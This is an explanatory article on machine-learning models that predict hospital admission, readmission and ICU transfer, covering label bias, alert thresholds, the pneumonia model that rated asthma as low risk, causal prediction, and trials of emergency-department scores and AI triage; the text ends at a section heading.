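# Machine-learning predictions of hospital admission, readmission and ICU transfer, and the safety of acting on them

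## What these models predict and how a score leads to action

Hospitals and health services use statistical models to predict what will happen to individual patients. Much of this work concerns four events: emergency admission from the community, admission from the emergency department, return to hospital soon after discharge, and deterioration on a ward. Deterioration usually means an unplanned move to an intensive care unit (ICU), a cardiac arrest or death within a set time. Software calculates a patient's risk or score from records that staff already keep. The simplest scores use points tables that a nurse can add up by hand. Others come from machine learning, in which a program searches past patients' records for combinations of measurements that preceded the event.

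Such predictions are now routine in US hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 69% used predictive models. On a separate question about particular uses, 70% reported predicting the course or risks of inpatients, and 59% reported identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up.

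### Who acts on each prediction

Models of emergency admission from the community typically predict months or a year ahead. Their scores go to general practitioners, community nurses and the managers who plan their work. These staff can offer a care plan, a medication review or regular visits. In the emergency department, models predict admission within hours. A doctor there decides whether to admit each patient, and a bed manager needs to know how many patients will be admitted. Readmission models usually predict returns within 30 days, and the ward team planning the discharge and the nurses who telephone afterwards can act on them. A deterioration score covers the next few hours or days. The ward nurse often sees it first and may call a doctor or a rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to a worsening patient on an ordinary ward.

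A false alarm about next year's admissions may lead to an unnecessary phone call, while one on the ward may take a critical-care nurse away from someone sicker. A cardiac arrest is always a bad outcome, but an admission is often the right treatment, so a service that tries to prevent admissions has to work out which ones its patients could do without.

### How a model comes out of health records

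Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, built a ward model at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They started with 72,419 ward stays of at least 30 hours between 2019 and 2024. For each child who went on to intensive care and deteriorated, they wound the record back from the transfer by 24 hours, then by 12, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and used only earlier data. For a child who never went, they drew a random moment in the stay and wound back from there in the same way. The inputs were vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, diagnoses, procedures and nursing assessments: more than 5,000 candidate variables, of which the final model used 647. (A version with 62 variables did about as well.)

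The label, the recorded event that a model is trained to predict, was a transfer to intensive care followed within 12 hours by death, a breathing tube, newly started non-invasive ventilation or drugs to support the circulation. A death on the ward also counted. Only 1.1% of stays ended this way. The team used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. They trained a model for each of the seven time gaps and averaged the seven predictions.

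A flexible model can in effect memorise its training patients, so a fair test uses different ones. The Philadelphia team trained its model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023 and 2024, excluding from the test any child who had appeared in the earlier years. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as a test on patients from a different place, period or setting, so the Philadelphia test qualifies. It is a mild form, since the building, the laboratory and most record-keeping habits stay the same.

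In *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission*, Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that runs when a Taiwanese emergency department admits a patient to a general ward. It predicts whether the patient will have a cardiac arrest, be put on mechanical ventilation or be transferred to an ICU within the next 48 hours. They excluded all data recorded after the moment of admission, because a model with access to a later ventilator order would do well in testing but be useless on the ward. They used data from 169,807 patients at two large medical centres, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning the settings and 10% for a first test. They then tested the finished model on 54,515 patients at a regional hospital.

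Developers must also choose how to handle missing values. The Philadelphia team replaced a missing laboratory value with the median from the training patients. Cheng and colleagues estimated missing values from the rest of the record and also gave the model a marker for each gap, reasoning that the absence of a test may itself be informative. A doctor who is not worried about a patient may order fewer tests, so the model may be drawing on the staff's judgment of the patient as well as on the patient's physiology.

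### Labels that record what staff decided

The same difficulty is more serious in the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. A doctor decides on every admission and ICU transfer, and the number of free beds can affect that decision.

Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, compared the admission rates of doctors working in the same emergency department, using 2.1 million visits to 105 departments in the US Veterans Affairs system. They adjusted for arrival time, room, triage severity, and the patient's age and sex. Among patients with chest pain, doctors at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6% and doctors at the 90th admitted 56.6%. The two groups' patients were about equally ill beforehand, and those who saw the high admitters were no less likely to die within a month or a year. The doctor's identity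 explained 9.3% of the variation in chest-pain admissions, compared with 4.4% for triage severity and 5.8% for age. For abdominal pain, the doctor's identity explained 3.0%. Nine in ten of these patients were men, and one health system employed all the doctors, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The pattern probably does, because *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* (2024) cites earlier work that found substantial variation between US regions, between hospitals and between doctors at the same hospital.

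Suppose two patients of the same age arrive with the same chest pain and the same test results, and one doctor admits the first while another sends the second home. The training data now contain both outcomes for medically identical cases, so a model can do no better than predict a probability in between. That probability is a fair estimate of how often the department's doctors admit such patients, but not of how many of them need a bed. A bed manager can use it as it stands, because an admitted patient occupies a bed whether or not the admission was necessary. A doctor who consults it about whether to admit learns only how often colleagues admit similar patients.

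Free beds have a similar effect on ICU transfer. *Impact of Intensive Care Unit Type and Organizational Factors on Mortality* (2026) reports that intensive care accounts for only 2–8% of hospital beds in most countries. Stelfox and colleagues (2012), in a study summarised by The Hospitalist, followed ward patients in Calgary for whom an emergency team was called after a sudden decline. Staff moved 21.4% of these patients to intensive care when more than two ICU beds were free, 14.5% when one was free and 11.6% when none were. This trend remained after adjustment for differences among the patients, doctors and hospitals, though the estimate for a full unit was imprecise. Deaths in hospital did not differ significantly. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* reports that units that usually had free beds took younger patients, and more patients at both extremes of severity,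 than units where beds were scarce. So patients with the same vital signs may be labelled as positive or negative examples in the training data depending on how many ICU beds were free.

Tweedy and colleagues criticize an earlier children's model for using any ICU transfer as its label, because they argue that transfers reflect clinicians' judgment, the number of patients already in the ICU, and staffing. They therefore required signs of real decline after the transfer. But this stricter label excludes children who never needed a ventilator because staff moved them early, which is the outcome an early warning is meant to produce. The team left such stays out of the training and the main test, then included them in a secondary analysis.

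A stricter label still depends partly on staff decisions. The model in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) predicts death, the start of drugs that raise blood pressure, or the start of mechanical ventilation. The last two are treatments that staff decide to start, though they presumably follow illness more closely than a change of bed does. Death is the only one of the three that doesn't record a decision to treat, but it still depends on the care that came before it.

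### One alert, a thousand patients

Software raises an alert for every patient whose score reaches a set level, the threshold. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 3%, or 30 people, will deteriorate in the next day. If the alert's sensitivity, the share of these 30 patients it flags, is 60%, it catches 18 and misses 12. If its specificity, the share of the other patients it does not flag, is 95%, it also flags 5% of the other 970, producing about 48 false alerts. Staff therefore receive about 66 alerts, of which 18 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event, is about 27%.

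Now move the same alert to a ward where only 1% will deteriorate and leave sensitivity and specificity alone.

| Per 1,000 patients | 3% deteriorate | 1% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will deteriorate | 30 | 10 |
| True alerts | 18 | 6 |
| Missed patients | 12 | 4 |
| False alerts | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| PPV | 27% | 11% |

The second ward has about as many false alerts as the first, because nearly everyone on both wards is well, but only a third as many true alerts. A nurse there will answer about nine alerts to find one patient in trouble.

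Real models give similar results. In the Philadelphia test years, 0.9% of stays had the event. With the threshold set for a specificity of 95%, the model caught 58% of cases a day ahead, with a PPV of 10%. Lowering the threshold to give a specificity of 90% raised the share of cases caught to 74% and cut the PPV to 7%. This test scored each stay only once for each time gap. A live system recalculates the score through the day, so a child who doesn't have the event has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

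The same Philadelphia model, at the same distance of 24 hours, had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.91. Research papers report this measure most prominently. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the event above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each comparison pairs one patient of each kind, so the AUROC does not depend on how rare the event is, and a model can score above 0.9 even when nine in ten of its alerts are false. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUROC as a measure of ranking against critics who call it misleading for rare events, but they also hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

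A model can rank patients less accurately at a hospital where it wasn't trained. The best of the Taiwanese models had an AUROC of 0.87 at the centres that supplied its training data, but 0.82 at the regional hospital.

The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rate at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he should have. A crude check of calibration divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. If a model from the 3%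 ward kept giving patients on the 1% ward an average risk of 3%, it would predict 30 events where 10 occurred, a ratio of one-third. A fuller check plots predicted against observed risk across the whole range, since a model can overestimate risk for some patients and underestimate it for others.

### Where to set the threshold

Some developers choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine. The threshold should depend on the decision at hand and be set at the lowest risk at which a sensible clinician would act. A clinician who would act at a risk of 10%, but not below, accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, and so values the benefit of a true positive at nine times the harm of a false positive.

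Net benefit turns this into a single figure. With n patients, TP true positives and FP false positives,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

At p = 10% the weight p/(1 − p) is one-ninth. On the 3% ward the alert's net benefit is 0.018 − 0.0485/9, or about 0.0126. Vickers and colleagues explain the unit as true positives, so the alert is worth as much as one that found 12.6 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Acting on everyone gives 0.030 − 0.970/9, or about −0.078, which is far worse than the zero from acting on no one. On the 1% ward the alert's net benefit is 0.006 − 0.0495/9, or 0.0005, which is half a patient per 1,000.

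Net benefit is above zero exactly when the PPV is above the threshold p. On the 1% ward the PPV is 10.8%, just above the 10% threshold. If the response were more burdensome and staff thought it worthwhile only at a 20% risk, the same alert would have a net benefit of about −0.006 on that ward, and it would be better to switch it off. On the 3% ward the alert would still be worth having.

The value of p depends on how well the response works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a preventive drug that causes serious side effects in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effects, it breaks even for a patient whose risk is 10%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the break-even point is 5%. By the same arithmetic, a drug that cuts the risk by only a hundredth breaks even at 100%, so no prediction, however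 accurate, could justify giving it. Net benefit as usually computed has no separate term for how well the response works. The formula counts a benefit for every true positive, so someone has to establish by other means that reaching the patient early helps.

### NEWS, and three uses of a score

Ward models usually have to outperform the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points table from the Royal College of Physicians in London. Staff give 0 to 3 points for each of six observations (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness), depending on how far it is from normal, and add 2 if the patient is receiving oxygen. The table also sets thresholds for action, with an urgent review at a total of 5 and an emergency response at 7. Anyone at the bedside can see why a total is high.

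Cheng and colleagues found that NEWS had an AUROC of 0.71 at their own centres and 0.67 at the regional hospital. Both were well below their model's results, partly because the model used more information. NEWS was calculated from one set of vital signs taken at admission, while the model also used triage readings, blood tests, medical history and treatments. Nurses ordinarily recalculate NEWS throughout the stay, but the comparison tested it at only one moment.

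A hospital can use a score from any source in three ways. It can display the number, for example in a column of the electronic patient list, and leave staff to interpret it. Each reader then applies their own threshold or ignores the column. It can attach an alert, so that a score above a fixed level pages a nurse or summons a rapid response team, who examine the patient and decide what to do. Or it can act on the score automatically, so that a score above the threshold enrols the patient in a care programme or determines their place in the queue for a bed.

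A bad label or a badly placed threshold can do more damage when a score triggers an action automatically than when it is displayed to a doctor. A doctor can discount the score on learning that a colleague started the oxygen as a precaution, whereas an automatic rule would trigger the action anyway. But a displayed score may lead to no action at all. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, advises health systems to demand evidence, before deploying a model, that its output leads to a clear clinical action and that the local workflow can absorb it.

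### How many hospitals check their models

The 1% ward shows why a hospital should test a model on its own patients, even if the model has done well elsewhere. In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, hospitals report what proportion of their predictive models they have evaluated on local data for accuracy and for bias, and what proportion they have monitored after introduction (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*).

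Paige Nong and colleagues' study of the 2023 survey produced the first widely cited figures, which the University of Minnesota summarised. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive models had checked at least some of them for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% monitored them after introduction. Fewer had checked all or most of their models; 71% had done so for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% for bias, up from 44%. The 2025 analysis by Richwine and colleagues gives no figures on checking. It reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive models, which is hard to compare with Chang and colleagues' 71% for 2024 because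 the 2024 figure covers only models integrated with the electronic health record. The 2025 figure for those models alone is 57%.

These answers are self-reported, typically by the hospital's chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals invited replied in 2024. That year, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. A yes could mean anything from calculating a single AUROC to regularly counting true and false alerts at the threshold in use.

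Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely than larger, urban and system-affiliated ones to report evaluating models locally. Their patients may also be the least like those in the training data.

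## The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh tried to work out which patients with pneumonia could safely be treated at home. Home treatment cost far less and was usually more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and give the others antibiotics to take at home. One of the project's programs learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data, but a doctor who relied on it would have sent home patients with asthma who needed hospital care.

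### Eight methods and 14,199 inpatients

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 US hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 variables from more than 250, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. (The database kept the most abnormal finding from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some of the inputs may have come after the decision to admit.)

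The team built eight models from 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included a neural network, a program that learns if-then rules, a method that looks up the 400 most similar past patients, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. The team counted deaths among the patients each model rated safest, from the safest 10% up to the safest 60%, and didn't report AUROCs. Among the safest 30%, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model, and the models never differed by more than one percentage point.

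In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues penalized the rule-learning program more for rating a patient who died as low risk than for rating a survivor as high risk. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients (35%) low risk. Of these, 15 died, or 1%, which was the rate the project's clinicians were aiming for.

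*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUROC of 0.843 for logistic regression on the 14,199 inpatients, and about 0.02 higher for the neural network. On a second dataset it reports a much wider gap, with 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These last two figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which covers 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of them treated at home. The outcome in that study was death, a severe complication or an ICU admission for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

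The wide gap between the network and logistic regression probably overstates the network's advantage. The same kind of logistic regression had reached 0.83 when the team trained it on 1,200 patients, but it fell to 0.77 with all 1,601 training patients, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The rule learner, whose model people could read, reached 0.85, within about 0.01 of the network.

### Why the rule was true and dangerous

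Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 one prints the asthma rule. The account comes from Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and colleagues. They explain that doctors usually admitted patients with asthma and pneumonia directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other people with pneumonia. The 46 variables did not include intensive care, so the program linked asthma to a lower risk of death without accounting for the treatment. The project meant to use the predictions to decide which patients would get hospital care. Patients with asthma would have been sent home as low risk, without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

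The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how many died. In slides for a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Doctors may also have admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they would others. Because the data covered only admitted patients, those with asthma would then have been less ill from the start. The cause matters for correcting the model, because someone who comes in early with a mild infection may be safe at home, while someone who survived because of intensive care would not have been.

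Cooper and colleagues had recognised the general problem in 1997. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would provide the ideal data, but they judged this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They planned to use records of patients treated at home and patients treated in hospital, and to make a separate prediction for each setting.

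The 2005 paper's data included such records, but its network still made only one prediction per patient. Following those predictions would have meant sending home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, also with five bad outcomes. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues estimated that the drop in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year in US emergency departments. But their calculation assumes that the 132 of the 394 patients who were treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. They acknowledge this and call the analysis preliminary. They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving clinicians a mortality prediction reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The assumption may be good enough for most low-risk patients and still fail badly for a group that doctors have always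 treated differently.

### Two meanings of risk

Let X be what a doctor knows about a patient on arrival, A the treatment (home, ward or intensive care) and Y = 1 death. A model trained on past records estimates

P(Y = 1 | X) = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, A = a).

The term P(A = a | X) is how often doctors chose each treatment for patients like this one. Their past choices therefore affect the prediction even though treatment is not an input. A doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs a different quantity,

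P(Y^home = 1 | X),

which is the chance that such a patient would die if sent home, whatever doctors used to do.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients have the same age, vital signs and test results, and differ only in whether they have asthma.

| Invented figures | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Treated in intensive care | 800 (8 die) | 0 |
| Treated on a ward | 200 (12 die) | 1,000 (30 die) |
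| Risk under past treatment | 2% | 3% |
| Risk if all went home | 10% | 4% |

A model trained on these records would predict a 2% risk of death for patients with asthma and 3% for the others. Both figures are perfectly calibrated and would hold for new patients at the same hospital. If the hospital then sent home everyone below 2.5%, deaths in the asthma group would rise from 20 to 100. The AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem either. It is about 0.55 on the hospital's own records, but 0.38, worse than guessing, for the deaths that would occur if everyone went home.

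Whether the model is wrong depends on what it is for. Caruana describes the real pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for admissions. An insurer wants to know what will happen under the usual care.

The same confusion can occur with a much less dramatic treatment, such as statins, which lower cholesterol. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) discusses QRISK3, which predicts the risk of heart attack and stroke over ten years. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins, but ignored whether those people began taking them later. If statins work, the predicted risk is too low for someone who will never take them, and a doctor who reads it as the untreated risk may prescribe too little.

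### Reading the model and editing it

The team decided against using neural networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining the network without patients who had it, but worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find its weight on asthma and change it.

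Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression but can fit curves. It has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

with one function for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables. Each single-variable function can be drawn as a graph of how much that variable adds to or subtracts from the risk. An extra point on this scale takes a patient from a 10% risk to about 23%. The version with pairs had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, both of which are much harder to read. On these data, then, readability cost nothing in accuracy.

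The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert can set the graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause.

Those two findings count both for and against readable models as a safeguard. They showed up in the graphs, but the 1990s project had missed them despite having readable models of its own. Someone has to look at each graph and know enough medicine to object. That is feasible with 56 terms, but the same paper's model of hospital readmission had more than 4,000, and the team examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients. A reader is also most likely to notice a graph that slopes the wrong way. If past treatment had halved the danger of some condition, its graph would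 still slope upwards, but less steeply than it should, and probably nobody would question it.

Correlated variables are a second difficulty. If the team had deleted asthma from the data before training, the model could have assigned part of its effect to wheezing and chronic lung disease, which were also among the 46 variables and are common in people with asthma. This is presumably why Caruana insists on keeping a suspect variable in the model during training and editing it afterwards. That helps, but training may have divided the effect among several graphs, and setting one to zero leaves the others unchanged. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations and would change if variables were added or removed.

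It is also unclear what the edited value should be, and inpatient records can't supply it. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) describe how researchers and a physician used an editing tool to set the pneumonia model's asthma effect to zero. They call the edit conservative, since asthma may well raise the risk, and say that further experiments are needed. In the invented example, removing the effect would give both groups a risk of 2.5%, a quarter of the risk patients with asthma would face at home.

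The usual accuracy tests also can't show whether an edit is an improvement. In the invented example, the edit lowers the AUROC on hospital records from 0.55 to 0.50 but raises the AUROC for deaths at home from 0.38 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues found a small real case. Their model showed a sudden drop in risk after age 100, and when they flattened it for safety, measured accuracy fell by 0.0004.

### Predicting under a stated treatment

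An alternative to editing the model is to add treatment to it as an input. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a variable closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would probably make asthma by itself raise the predicted risk. If the added variable is the treatment itself, the model can predict each patient's risk with and without it.

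van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, argue for such predictions whenever a model is meant to guide treatment. In their example, a model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing lung tumours will die sooner, and a doctor withholds radiotherapy because they seem to have too little time left to benefit. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped most. Testing the model on new patients would not reveal the mistake, because its predictions are accurate.

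Others think the criticism of non-causal models has gone too far. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that any such model "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". They argue that such a model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome and does not have to show what would happen if someone intervened. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, also find non-causal predictions acceptable for many purposes, though they see a frequent need to predict the effects of interventions when a model supports decisions. This defence works for a bed manager's forecast but is weak for the pneumonia project, because the project's purpose was to change where patients were treated.

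The harder objection is that untreated risk is difficult to estimate in practice. Van Geloven and colleagues list three conditions for estimating it from ordinary records. The data must include whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome (exchangeability), a patient's untreated outcome must be the same in the imagined situation as in the real one (consistency), and patients of every kind must have had some chance of going untreated (positivity). The 1997 data fail the last condition because every patient in them was in hospital. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, favour taking a treatment's effect from clinical trials and using it to adjust the model. For hospital care in severe pneumonia, that would require the trial that Cooper and colleagues considered unethical.

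A trial can instead randomise clinicians, giving some groups access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. Cooper and colleagues had proposed much the same in 1997. Such a trial tests the whole policy without first needing an estimate of the untreated risk. Observational data can help where doctors disagree. Emergency doctors vary in how readily they admit patients with chest pain, so some patients have gone home while similar patients were admitted, and their outcomes can be compared. The records contain no such comparison for patients whom every doctor admits, who may have included those with asthma.

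## Deciding whom to admit from the emergency department

Sending the wrong patient home from the emergency department may contribute to a death, while admitting a patient unnecessarily fills a bed that somebody else needs and exposes the patient to the risks of a hospital stay. Doctors in the same department differ widely in how readily they admit, as Coussens and Ly found for chest pain, so it seems a good prediction could help. So far, the effect has depended heavily on when staff see the prediction and in what form.

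### A score shown after the doctor had a plan

*A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, a study of patients with sepsis from Maastricht University Medical Center+ in the Netherlands, found that machine learning predicted deaths better than internal medicine doctors did. It concluded that the results supported putting such tools into use.

The MARS-ED trial then tested the effect of showing doctors such a prediction. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 1,303 adults, with a median age of 69, to usual care with or without a score called RISKINDEX. The score estimates the risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests. Doctors in both groups first examined the patient and made a preliminary plan. They then answered three questions from the trial's protocol, *Machine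 learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*: whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, how concerned they were on a scale of 1 to 10, and how ill they found the patient on the same scale. The doctors of the 644 patients in the score group saw the score only after answering these questions, and then reported whether it changed their plan.

It changed one plan. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups.

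The score was nevertheless the better predictor. Its AUROC for death within 31 days was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), against 0.76 for the doctors' rating of severity, 0.74 for their concern and 0.73 for the surprise question. NEWS and two intensive care scores, APACHE II and SOFA, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.75. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, though, because a yes-or-no answer can't rank patients within each of the two groups it creates, and a doctor may be very concerned about a young patient with a dangerous infection who will almost certainly recover.

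The score matched doctors' expectations in 46.8% of cases, was higher than they expected in 26.6% and was lower in 24.6%. For about half of the patients, then, the doctor kept the plan despite an unexpected score.

The timing probably explains part of this. The doctors saw the score only after they had taken the history, read the test results and decided what to do, when they had the least reason to use it. Showing it last let the investigators measure the doctors' own judgment before the score could influence it, and then count every change of plan.

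The content of the score may matter just as much, because a patient's risk of death doesn't determine where they should be treated. A patient in the last weeks of cancer has a very high risk but may be better off at home, while a healthy 25-year-old with appendicitis has a tiny risk but needs an operation. A low score may also depend on the hospital care the patient is about to receive, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Doctors in a subgroup of the trial rated the score's added value as low. Separating the two explanations would require another group of doctors who saw the score before making a plan. Less experienced doctors predicted deaths less well, so they might benefit most from seeing the score first.

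The trial was large enough to show that doctors hardly ever changed their plans. With one change among 644 patients, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.9%, at least at this hospital and with the score shown this late. The trial can't show whether the score affects survival. Forty-five patients died in each group, 7.0% with the score and 6.8% without, which is compatible with anything from 2.6 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2.9 more. Detecting a fall in mortality from 7% to 6% would take about 9,500 patients in each group. But a larger trial of the same procedure would probably be a waste, because a score that leads to one changed plan in 644 can hardly affect who dies.

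The investigators enrolled a convenience sample in one department. They planned to recruit mainly during office hours, so the result may not hold for a junior doctor working alone at night.

### A recommended level on arrival

Triage nurses decide faster and with less information, before any doctor has a plan for the patient. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) explains that staff see patients at the top levels within minutes. Nurses choose among levels 3 to 5 mostly by guessing how many tests and treatments a patient will need, and give little weight to the risk of a bad outcome.

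Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied a machine-learning tool for this decision in three emergency departments of one health system in the northeastern United States. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. A model trained for each department uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to predict three outcomes: critical care (an ICU admission or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the software recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose another level.

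The tool therefore differs from RISKINDEX in two ways that could matter. It gives its recommendation while the nurse is still deciding, and it recommends a triage level, which is what the nurse has to choose.

Taylor and colleagues compared visits in the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 in all. The main change was that departments assigned fewer patients to the middle level and more to the low ones.

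| Triage level | Before (83,404 visits) | After (91,244 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4–5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Low-acuity patients can often go to a fast-track area where they don't need a bed, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest. The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

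Sending more people to the fast track would be dangerous if some of them were seriously ill. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, reports that after the change nurses recognised a larger share of the patients who went on to die in hospital or enter an ICU, and that critically ill patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The share of patients rated at levels 1 and 2 fell, so the nurses did not catch more of the critically ill simply by rating more people as urgent. If the patients were comparable in the two periods, the nurses were sorting them better.

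The study's design leaves some doubt about that comparison. The first department began using the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period ran through winter and spring and its "after" period through summer and autumn, when people come in with different illnesses. The number of visits also grew by more than 9%. Levin and colleagues attribute this growth to the time the tool freed, but extra patients with minor complaints would raise the low-level share even if nurses sorted patients as before. Those extra patients could explain only part of the increase, because low-level visits rose by 12,366 and all visits by only 7,840, which leaves at least 4,500 additional low-level visits unexplained.

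The results for individual nurses are also hard to interpret. Nurses who usually agreed with the recommendations outperformed the model alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than the model. Following the tool may have made nurses more accurate, but according to Jikguard, Taylor and colleagues accept that the first group may have been better nurses who knew when the recommendation was right.

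The study also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether faster and apparently better sorting saved lives. The tool's recommendations for levels 3 to 5 are based on predicted admission, so they partly reproduce the habits of the department's doctors. Johns Hopkins University developed the tool and licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of Danaher. Two of the researchers receive royalties and work for another Danaher subsidiary. In their economic analysis, which Danaher funded, the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs were fixed, but by only $0.9 million if costs rose with the number of visits.

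*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compares a different tool, a triage system supported by AI from the company Infermedica, with the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. It reports a far more striking result, with odds of death 61% lower under the AI-supported system than under Manchester triage. Few treatments have effects that large, and a triage system only changes the order and place in which patients are treated. A hospital should see this result repeated elsewhere before relying on it.

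### Predicting the admission for the bed manager

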